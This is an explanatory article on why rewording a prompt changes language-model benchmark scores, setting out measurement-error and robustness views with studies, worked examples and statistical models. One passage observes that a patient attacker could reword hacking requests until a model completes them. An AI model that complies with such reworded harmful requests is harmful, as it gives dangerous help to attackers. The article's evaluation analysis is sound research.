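# When rewording a prompt changes a model's score: measurement error or lack of robustness

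## How a score can change when only the wording changes

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Researchers test what a model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers, and reporting the share it gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and evaluators use them to assess risks, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

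A model's score often changes when an evaluator rewrites the instructions, relabels the answer options or leaves in a typo, even though the task and the correct answers stay the same. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about what it means for claims that a model can or cannot do something.

### From question to score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, lists four decisions that produce a benchmark score: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. An item is one question or task, and the template is the fixed text and layout around every item.

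Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) give a toy example in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The prompt opens with an instruction to decide which of two words, A or B, comes first in a sentence, followed by a solved example. Next comes the item, which consists of the sentence "Over the lazy dog" and the options "lazy" and "dog". The prompt ends with "ANSWER:", and the model has to continue from there. The capital letters, colons, line breaks and labels A and B belong to the template. An evaluator who relabels the options I and II creates a second wording of the same item.

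Next, a scoring rule marks the model's output right or wrong. Some rules let the model write a reply, then use a short piece of code to find the answer in it, for example by checking the opening words or the last line. Other rules need no reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), so an evaluator can check which answer option the model rates as most probable. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this: comparing the probabilities of the option letters, comparing those of the options' full text, and showing the model one option at a time.

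The rule used to find the answer in a model's output can affect the score as much as the model does. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers applied three such rules to the same set of answers, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. In another, they kept the model and the questions fixed, using MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Three set-ups scored between 75.20% and 77.20%. A fourth, which read the probability of each answer letter at the first position of a chat-style reply, scored 21.10%, slightly worse than random guessing among four options. It scored so low because that prompt format did not put the answer in the position the rule read.

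A change of wording can affect a model's score in two ways. It changes the text from which the model computes its answer, and it can also change the form of the reply, which affects the chance that the scoring rule recognises a correct answer. The cybersecurity tests in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) include a case where the second effect can occur, because the scoring code reads only the final answer line. A model that names the right technique elsewhere in its reply loses the point. The researchers put the same questions to ten models in three styles: bare, with four worked examples, and with a request to reason step by step. The gap between a model's best and worst style reached 40 percentage points, with a median of 7. Because each style produced new replies, that gap combines both effects.

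### Which changes count as rewording

Asking a model to reason step by step arguably changes more than the wording, and much of the dispute is about which changes count as rewording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps everything a reader needs to answer it. They had a language model check 2,400 of their own altered questions against this standard, and it flagged five. Those five failed because the edits damaged critical words, for example by breaking up "greater than". Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets a stricter standard, under which two wordings must also share the same item text, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, because otherwise they may not measure the same thing.

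Several quite different edits can meet the standard of Romanou and colleagues, though Messing would accept only changes to the template, since the others alter the item:

- A change to the template touches every item at once, for example a dash in place of a colon after "Answer".
- A paraphrase rewrites the question itself.
- Reordering the options moves the correct answer from, say, second place to fourth. Messing cites work on MMLU in which minor reorderings moved models by up to eight places in a ranking.
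- Typing errors, split words and stray spaces imitate what real users type.

A prompt can change without the evaluator's knowledge, because commercial providers may insert the current date into it on their own servers. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was given the same multiple-choice questions every day for a week in December 2025, its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, varied by up to 4%.

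A model's output can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Evaluators control the randomness of the output with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, but NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, partly because of how providers batch requests together. Evaluators can measure this variation by resampling, which means running the identical prompt again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of all variation in its experiments to repeated runs of the same model. An evaluator who tries two wordings once each and finds a difference cannot tell how much of it the wording caused.

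### The 2023 result

Sclar and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this effect. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by varying only separators, spacing, capitalisation and the numbering of options. It leaves the instruction unchanged except to keep its labels consistent. For each of 53 classification tasks, they drew ten formats at random, kept the worked examples the same, and recorded what they called the spread, which is accuracy under the best format minus accuracy under the worst.

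The median spread between the best and worst prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. Several tasks had spreads above 70 points, and the largest, on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Using larger models, adding worked examples or training models to follow instructions did not remove the effect. For GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the study, the team searched 320 formats per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

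Adding or removing colons in a prompt can change a model's accuracy substantially. In one task, the model reads a short passage and says which of four kinds of stereotype it concerns. When the valid answer with the highest probability counted as the model's choice, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. When the reply instead had to begin with the right answer, accuracy was 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. The better format also varied between models. In the pairs of models compared, a format that beat another on one model also did so on the second at most about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

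These models are now several generations old, and a spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it widens as more formats are tried. Tests published in 2026 on much stronger models found much smaller but persistent effects. Romanou and colleagues found that the worst variant of each kind of change lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 2.6 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by an average of 5.1. Some tests show almost no effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared prompting styles on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points, though models that already score 97% or more have little room to improve.

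### Three models with the same average

Rewording a prompt can change more than a model's total score. In an invented test of ten items, each in five wordings, three models each get 40 of their 50 answers right.

Model A answers eight of the ten items correctly under every wording and always misses the other two. Model B misses each item under exactly one of the five wordings, with two misses per wording. Model C gets all ten items right under four wordings and all ten wrong under the fifth.

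Three figures summarize a model's accuracy across different wordings. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all items and wordings. All-wordings accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right under every wording. Any-wording accuracy is the share that it gets right under at least one wording.

| Model | Score under each wording | Average accuracy | All-wordings accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
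|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

An evaluator who compared total scores across wordings, as Sclar and colleagues did, would detect the change in Model C's score but see no difference between A and B. Model C shows a wording effect, a shift in the whole test's score. Model B shows an item-by-wording interaction, in which a wording helps on some items and hurts on others, so individual answers change but the total does not. The last two columns distinguish A from B but not B from C.

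Real models can come close to Model B. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on four models, Sadrieh (2026) reports that a single template is rarely the best or the worst for every example, and that the interaction between phrasing and example accounts for 54% of example-level variability on average.

Chance alone can make a model look sensitive to wording. Suppose a model ignores the wording and gets any item right 80% of the time, at random. Over five wordings, it would get about a third of the items right every time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) and nearly all of them right at least once. Its all-wordings score would be low and its any-wording score very high, even though the wording had no effect. Only resampling answers to the same wording would show that the variation came from chance.

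### Three ways to read the differences

Messing treats the differences as measurement error, using a formal model in which the choice of wording is one of several sources of noise. On this view, the score to report is an average over many wordings, with a margin of error that accounts for the choice of wording. Models A, B and C would then all score 80%.

Romanou and colleagues attribute the differences to the model and call this brittleness. On the strong form of this view, a model that solves a problem in one phrasing but fails it in another does not have a robust ability to solve it, so Model A is far ahead of the other two.

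Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the change in scores to the test, because rigid scoring rules mark correct answers wrong when a new wording changes the form of the reply. Model C's score of zero might mean that the scoring code failed to parse its answers or, on a related explanation, that the fifth wording left the task unclear. In either case, the test would need fixing.

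The models' ranking depends on the measure. They tie on average accuracy, but Model A wins by 80 points on all-wordings accuracy and comes last on any-wording accuracy. A developer who says a model "can" do the ten tasks is relying on one of these measures, usually without saying which. The same is true of anyone who compares a model's score with those of human candidates, who normally see each question in only one wording.

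The difference between these models matters for safety. If the ten items were hacking tasks, Model A would fail two of them however an attacker phrased the request, but a patient attacker could get Model B or Model C to complete all ten by rewording it. If they were questions from hospital staff, whose phrasing varies, Model A would fail the same two every time, which the hospital could learn to expect, while Model B might fail any of them. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. When the skill is dangerous, the worst case for other people is the model's best result. NAAIMES also stresses elicitation, the effort to find prompts and settings that produce the level of performance an evaluator wants to measure, because a prompt that suits a model badly is poor evidence of what it could do with a better one.

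## The view that wording effects are measurement error

On this view, a model has a stable level of skill at a task, and the score from each wording measures that skill with a small error. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers have long estimated abilities they cannot observe directly, using answers that depend partly on how the questions were asked.

### True scores and testing conditions

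Classical test theory starts from a single equation:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of a test, if no repetition influenced the next. Error is the difference between their score on one sitting and that average, and it can come from a lucky guess, a poor night's sleep or a badly phrased question. An examiner reduces error by testing more and averaging the scores.

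*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models. It treats a capability such as mathematical reasoning as a construct, a quality that nobody can measure directly, and benchmark scores as indicators of it. Confusing phrasing produces an error specific to one question, and using many questions can overcome such errors.

The classical equation puts every kind of error into one term, so an examiner cannot use it to work out whether more questions, more markers or a second day of testing would help most. Lee Cronbach and colleagues addressed this in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), the founding work of generalizability theory, and Robert Brennan published a textbook on the theory in 2001. The theory treats each condition of testing as a draw from a wider set that the examiner would have accepted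 just as readily. An essay exam with six topics and two markers could have used other topics and markers, and the quantity of interest is the average score over all the acceptable ones.

In this theory, a pilot study measures how much scores vary with each condition, such as the topic or the marker, and the examiner uses the results to work out how many topics and markers a future exam needs. A benchmark's prompt template can easily be treated as another condition, because the evaluator who wrote "Answer:" would usually have accepted "ANSWER -" as an equally good way to ask.

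Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, made a related argument in 1973 against what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose forty people read twenty verbs more slowly than twenty nouns. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those forty words. But the experimenter wants to conclude something about verbs and nouns in general, and another forty words might give a different result. Clark objected that researchers treated the words they chose as if they were the whole language. He wanted them to treat words as a sample, as they already did with participants.

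Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate how often such experiments report a difference that does not exist. In extreme cases, standard analyses that allowed for variation only among participants, or only among words, could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false alarms, which at the customary 5% threshold would mean a false alarm at least half the time. Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say that Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed language and memory experiments over the next two decades.

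By the same reasoning, a benchmark with 10,000 questions and one template samples many questions but only one of the possible ways of asking them.

### Messing's model of total evaluation error

Messing turns these ideas into a statistical model for tests of language models. He calls it total evaluation error, after a tradition in survey research that treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. The statistical model describes a single graded output, from one language model answering one item in one wording at one temperature on one run. It represents the output's score as the overall average plus a term for each factor that could raise or lower the score.

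Messing treats items and wordings as samples, because evaluators want to generalise to items and wordings they did not try. He treats the model and the temperature as fixed, because evaluators usually choose those on purpose. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical deviations) add up. Each variance then shrinks according to how many separate draws the evaluator averages over:

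| Source of variation | What it captures | Its variance is divided by the number of |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some questions are harder than others | items |
| Wording | A wording raises or lowers scores on the whole test | wordings |
| Model | Models differ in their average, if the test averages over several | models |
| Item by wording | A wording helps on some items and hurts on others | items × wordings |
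| Item by temperature | Some items respond more to randomness in the output | items |
| Wording by temperature | Some wordings respond more to that randomness | wordings |
| Item by model | Models find different items hard | items × models |
| Wording by model | A wording suits some models better than others | wordings × models |
| Remaining combinations | Effects specific to a mix of several conditions | items × wordings × models |
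| Repeated runs | Chance differences between identical calls | items × wordings × models × runs |

"Model" in this table can mean the model under test or a judge, a second language model that grades the replies.

The number of items does not appear in the row for wording because adding items does not reduce the error from wording. If a wording lowers the score by three points across the whole test, a thousand more questions in the same wording will not remove that effect. Similarly, a pollster with a slanted question cannot remove the slant by interviewing more people. The extra interviews only give a more precise figure for the slanted question.

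A worked example shows how much this matters. Take a test of 400 items on which a model gets about 80% right. The choice of items alone gives that score a standard error, its typical distance from the value it estimates, of 2 percentage points. Suppose that wordings also vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, so that a typical wording lands about 4 points above or below the average over all wordings. Leaving out the interaction between items and wordings, the combined standard error is:

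| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 400 items | √(16 + 4) | 4.5 points |
| 1 wording, 4,000 items | √(16 + 0.4) | 4.05 points |
| 8 wordings, 400 items | √(16/8 + 4) | 2.45 points |

Using ten times as many items requires ten times as many model calls and barely reduces the error, while using eight wordings requires eight times as many calls and almost halves it. If the interaction is small, the evaluator could reduce the error to 2.45 points without extra model calls by giving each eighth of the items a different wording.

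The example also shows why a larger test can be more misleading. An evaluator with 4,000 items who counted only the error from the choice of items would report a 95% margin of about plus or minus 1.2 points, when the real margin is close to 8. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. He had language models judge the same pairs and calculated 95% intervals in the usual way, from one judge with one set of instructions. With 100 pairs, the intervals contained the target value about as often as they should. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of that one set-up.

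Reporting results for a single wording also leaves room for selective reporting. Messing calculates the expected gain from reporting only the best of several set-ups as a multiple of the standard deviation between them. For eight wordings, that multiple is about 1.4. In the example above, a developer who tried eight wordings and published only the best score would gain nearly 6 points on average without changing the model.

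The wording term matters less when an evaluator only wants to know which of two models is better. If a wording lowers both scores by 4 points, the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes when a wording suits one model better than the other, and the wording-by-model term represents this effect.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured a similar effect with judges instead of wordings. Nine judge models graded the output of 42 systems, and Anand estimated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems. With a single judge, reliability on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, levelled off at 0.60 however many questions Anand assumed, because each judge favoured certain systems and more questions could not cancel that. When Anand counted only the six current-generation judges, the ceiling rose to about 0.80. A test's reliability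 therefore depends on which judges the evaluator considers acceptable, and the same problem arises with wordings.

### How large the wording term is in practice

Messing applied the full model to MMLU, using 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeated runs. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. The terms involving wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between items accounted for about 80%. The wording share rose to 6.1% in a version of the model better suited to right-or-wrong answers.

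He also tested how an evaluator should use a fixed number of model calls. The strategy derived from the model was to add questions first, then wordings once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times in one wording gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this strategy did. Asking each question once in one wording did well until the questions ran out, after which its error stopped falling. When many calls were available, the derived strategy had roughly half that error. People who hold this view can therefore accept that adding questions should sometimes come before adding wordings.

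The MMLU result may not generalise to longer tests or other wordings. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the total error on a test of 200 items. With ten times as many items, the error terms that involve items would fall to about a tenth, and the same formula suggests that wording's share could reach about 15%. The result also rests on only four wordings. If wording effects are normally distributed, their true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times an estimate from a sample that small.

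Messing's safety experiment varied a different kind of wording, the instructions given to the models that judged the replies. He took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that funded his salary for the work. Four models gave 141 usable replies, and three judge models rated each reply as safe or unsafe. The prompts to the four tested models stayed the same, so the experiment measures how stable the ratings are, not whether a reworded request would draw out an unsafe reply.

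The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular replies, and 12.4% from judges responding differently to the same change in their instructions. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. Using three judges and three sets of instructions cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Adding two more sets of instructions and eight repeated runs raised the cost to 120 times the original and cut the standard error by only another 5%. On this evidence, an evaluator with money for extra runs should spend it on more judges.

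### Proposals to test with many wordings

The call to test with many wordings came before Messing's model. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, ran 20 models on 39 tasks using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote most of them, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another with the same meaning. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%.

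The team also measured how closely different instructions agreed on the ranking of models across 25 tasks. Agreement was strong on only two tasks, and on 15 at least one pair of instructions produced roughly opposite rankings. With 175 paraphrases of a task there are more than 15,000 pairs, so one such pair is easier to find than it sounds. Still, on 21 of the 25 tasks, the models' performance differed between instructions by more than chance would explain. The models are old and small by current standards, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its present size.

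Mizrahi and colleagues suggested that the developer of a model should look at its performance across many instructions, while a company building a product should compare models by their scores under each model's best instruction, since the company can choose the instruction it uses. The choice changed the result on one set of language puzzles, where models built on Meta's LLaMA matched models built on Google's T5 under their best instructions but fell behind on average.

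Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, give a method for deciding how many wordings to test. They treat a model's score as a random quantity that depends on which meaning-preserving wording the evaluator draws, and they assume that all such wordings are equally likely. The evaluator chooses an acceptable margin, such as one percentage point with 90% confidence, then runs a cheap reference model on 100 wordings and checks how close smaller random subsets come to the result for all 100. The smallest subset size that stays within the margin sets the number of wordings for every model in the comparison. With a wording standard deviation of 4 points, as in the example above, that margin would take roughly 44 wordings.

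The team tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the standard deviation across wordings was about 3 points or less, and in the other three it was between 5 and 8 points. Some of that variation has causes other than wording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the team drew a new random sample of 1,000 questions for each wording, which by itself moves a score of around 40% by one to two points. GPT-4o also ran at a temperature of 1, so its answers would have varied even under one wording.

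Running dozens of wordings on a large benchmark takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* presents a method that runs only some combinations of items and wordings and estimates the results for the rest. It estimates the whole distribution of scores across wordings, so an evaluator can find a typical score or a poor one.

Government measurement scientists have adopted part of this approach. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included, and its estimate has a wider margin of error. Two models can therefore differ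 clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The report analyses 22 models with a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives the example of two sets of puzzles on which a group of models scored about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about small tables than on problems about logical validity, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

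NIST's definition of generalized accuracy covers questions beyond those tested but does not mention other wordings of the same question. Adding wordings would be a small mathematical change, but an evaluator would have to define the full set of acceptable wordings.

### Whether all wordings measure the same thing

Averaging scores across wordings only makes sense if the wordings are exchangeable, meaning that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing results, to expect one to score higher than another. Messing's strict definition of a rewording, which requires even the answer format to stay the same, helps meet this condition.

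His MMLU study shows how much the result depends on the definition. He wrote a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until the system cut them off. He excluded it because it broke his rule on answer format. If he had kept it and counted the cut-off replies as wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion follows from the rule and seems reasonable. But the 2.7% describes only the wordings that passed the rule, and it is not unusual for a user to forget to ask for a single letter.

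Messing applies the idea more loosely to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. He counts each harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools and runs its loop of actions, as another wording. When he reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, the published margins of error separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none once he accounted for the harness. But a harness with better tools may let a model do things it otherwise could not, and that difference is hard to see as noise around one fixed level of skill.

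Kearns describes a test from psychology that could help settle which wordings measure the same thing. Indicators of the same construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with indicators of something else. So models that do well under one wording should generally do well under the others. The weak agreement that Mizrahi and colleagues found on their language puzzles could mean that the paraphrases tested different things, or that the models were so close in skill that small errors changed their ranking.

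Even when every wording measures the same construct, nobody has a list of all possible wordings to sample from. Lior and colleagues assume that each wording is equally likely because each preserves the meaning, but they note that other distributions are possible. The average score depends on this assumption. Model C from the earlier example, which fails only under the fifth wording, averages 80% if the five wordings are equally common. If only one user in a hundred writes the fifth wording, the average is 99%. If half of users do, it is 50%.

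Classical test theory defines the true score as an average, so the errors around it must average to zero whatever causes them. A model could have a true score of 80% because it has a stable skill at that level or because it knows the answers but misreads one phrasing in five. An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from the true score alone.

The margin of error is also a poor guide to individual answers, because the variance from the item-by-wording interaction is divided by the number of items times the number of wordings. On a large test, this variance adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the average, even if many individual answers change with every rewording. Messing's 2.7% is therefore compatible with considerable instability on particular questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes this criticism of aggregate accuracy in general, and recommends publishing all-wordings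 and any-wording accuracy alongside the average.

### Whether the average matters to any user

One objection to averaging over wordings is that users get the answer to the wording they typed, so a model's 80% average score across fifty templates does not help someone whose wording fails.

Defenders of averaging can reply that the average predicts accuracy over many users. Suppose 1,000 hospital staff each ask a model a question in their own words. If the test sampled questions and wordings like theirs, an average accuracy of 80% predicts about 800 correct answers. A score from a single template predicts the result only for staff who write like the template's author. Similarly, an insurer needs the average number of accidents per driver to set premiums, even though no driver has exactly that number.

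The reply is weaker for a person who always words questions the same way. Someone who always writes in the fifth style gets no correct answers from Model C, and the average does not show this. Evaluators who average can still show it by publishing the spread of scores across wordings next to the average, as Lior and colleagues recommend. The spread would not reveal the problem with Model B, whose total score is the same for every wording, so the hospital would get no warning that two nurses who ask the same question in different words can get different answers.

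## The view that wording effects show a lack of robustness

Researchers who hold this view attribute the conflicting answers the two nurses got to the model itself. If it answers one phrasing correctly and another wrongly, its correct answer depended partly on the phrasing, so that answer is weaker evidence of ability than it seemed.

### Invariance as a test of understanding

The argument starts from how people judge each other. Suppose a pupil answers 56 when a teacher asks for "seven times eight" and 54 when the teacher asks for "the product of seven and eight". If the pupil knows what "product" means, the pupil has probably memorised a reply to the first phrase, and the teacher will not average the two answers and give half credit. Someone who understands a question should give the same answer however it is worded, because the answer depends on the meaning, which has not changed.

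*Same Question, Different Answers* expresses this as a condition, where f(x) is the model's response to a prompt x and T is any change that preserves the prompt's meaning:

f(x) = f(T(x))

A model is invariant to rewording if it gives the same answer when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not. Researchers can test for invariance without knowing the correct answer, because two conflicting answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be correct.

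People who hold this view also have a reply to the comparison with exam error. A pupil who slept badly may do better the next day, but a model at temperature zero gives much the same answer to the same wording every time, so a wording that fails once will usually fail again. Generalizability theory can still count the failure as error, but a user who writes that wording will keep running into it.

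Researchers tested language software for invariance well before chatbots. In 2019, Gan and Ng found that paraphrasing questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, substantially lowered accuracy. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues made invariance a standard check in CheckList, a method for testing language software. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) describes the principle as changing an input in a way that should not change its label and checking that the prediction stays the same. For example, a program that sorts airline reviews into positive and negative should classify a review the same way whether the passenger flew to Chicago or Dallas. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied the same test to factual knowledge and found that language models often answered paraphrased queries inconsistently.

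### Why phrasing might matter to a model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, offered an explanation. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their figures are now history.

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word across a huge amount of internet text. McCoy and colleagues expected this training to affect every task, including tasks where probability should not matter. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common on the internet, when the correct answer is probable text, and when the prompt is probable.

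Their results on eleven tasks fitted the predictions. For example, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. When it encoded sentences in a simple cipher, it scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones.

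Only the cipher comparison resembles rewording, because a paraphrase changes the probability of the prompt but not the task or the answer. That comparison also shows the weakest of the three effects. McCoy and colleagues report that models "sometimes" do better on probable inputs, and that the probability of the output matters more. They also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Their theory gives a reason to expect unusual phrasings to lower accuracy, but it does not predict a large loss, and it is of little use for estimating how much phrasing matters to a model in 2026.

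If the explanation is right, a benchmark written in familiar textbook style will overstate how well a model serves people who write in other ways.

### How many answers change

*Same Question, Different Answers* tests invariance in detail. A University of Maryland team tested 13 models, ranging from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing from options, and picked the most probable token at every step.

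GPT-4.1-mini wrote each paraphrase following a hint, such as to reorder the clauses, swap in synonyms or use a formal tone. The team then discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original as too similar. GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that each version logically implied the other. Five people then examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

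Average scores barely moved. Averaging over the wordings instead of using only the original one typically changed a model's accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers changed far more often:

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average accuracy | All-wordings accuracy | Any-wording accuracy | Questions with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
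| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQA | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's average is within a point of its original score, but its replies to 29.7% of the questions received conflicting labels ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted"). Some of these conflicts are between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer. The gap between any-wording and all-wordings accuracy excludes those cases and implies that GPT-4.1 answered about 24% of the questions correctly in some wordings but not in others.

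These changes don't show in the average because gains and losses cancel. The team compared GPT-4.1's reply to each original question with the reply it gave under most wordings. Of the questions it had answered correctly, 11.3% were no longer correct by this majority vote, which lowered its score by 4.3 points. Of the questions it had not answered correctly, 7.2% became correct, which added 4.4 points. The total rose by 0.1 points even though nearly 9% of the questions gained or lost a correct answer.

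This cancelling also counts against the explanation that models have memorised the benchmark questions. Memorisation would make the original wording easier than any paraphrase, but models often failed on the original and succeeded on a paraphrase. It may still explain part of the results on GSM8K, where all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across wordings than on the original.

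Faulty paraphrases would lower the scores on GSM8K too. People agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the pairs there, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement marks a faulty paraphrase and the faults fall at random, nearly half of the questions would have at least one. The team reran the analysis with only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. The share of questions on which a model's original answer and majority answer received different labels fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. So faulty paraphrases probably caused a good part of the measured instability in the stronger models on this benchmark, but little of it in the weaker ones.

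The study's tables give two different all-wordings accuracies for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%, so its results on the factual benchmarks are safer to rely on. The team also ran each wording only once, so chance could account for some of the changed answers.

Larger models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. On TruthfulQA, the gap between any-wording and all-wordings accuracy for the largest Qwen 3 model was 31 points without long reasoning and 18 points with it, though the second figure comes from fewer questions (275 rather than 388). None of the 13 models is a current frontier model. Romanou and colleagues measured small losses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which suggests that the same test would find fewer changed answers in such models.

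Failing the invariance condition is evidence against an ability, but a model can satisfy it without having the ability. Llama 3.1 8B, in the last row of the table, had by far the fewest conflicts of the four models, but it declined to answer 96% of the questions and got fewer than 1% right. A model that always declines satisfies the condition perfectly.

### One person, one prompt

The Maryland figures illustrate the objection that an average score is little help to a person who sends one prompt and gets one answer. Someone who asks GPT-4.1 a SimpleQA question has about a 37% chance of a correct answer, as the average predicts. But they cannot tell whether their question is among the 25% that the model gets right in every wording or the 24% where getting it right depends on the wording. Rewording the question helps only if they can recognise the right answer.

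The risk is also greater for some users than for others. *Same Question, Different Answers* raises this as a fairness concern, because people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, cultural background and command of the language. People who have learned how to write prompts would then get better service from the same model.

Sensitivity to wording does more harm when a model takes actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan". They argue that an agent that handles only the first request can't be trusted with the requests a real service receives.

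A model's average score can fall because its best work gets worse or because its results become more erratic. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate these causes by running each instruction ten times and scoring every run from 0 to 100. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, which measures how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average falls from 90 to 60. It has lost aptitude if it now scores about 60 every time, but it has kept its aptitude and become unreliable if it scores 95 on some runs and 20 on others.

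Laban and colleagues used this split to study conversations in which a user reveals a request piece by piece. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In these conversations, the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by 50 points on average. The models' best runs stayed fairly good, so most of the loss was in reliability.

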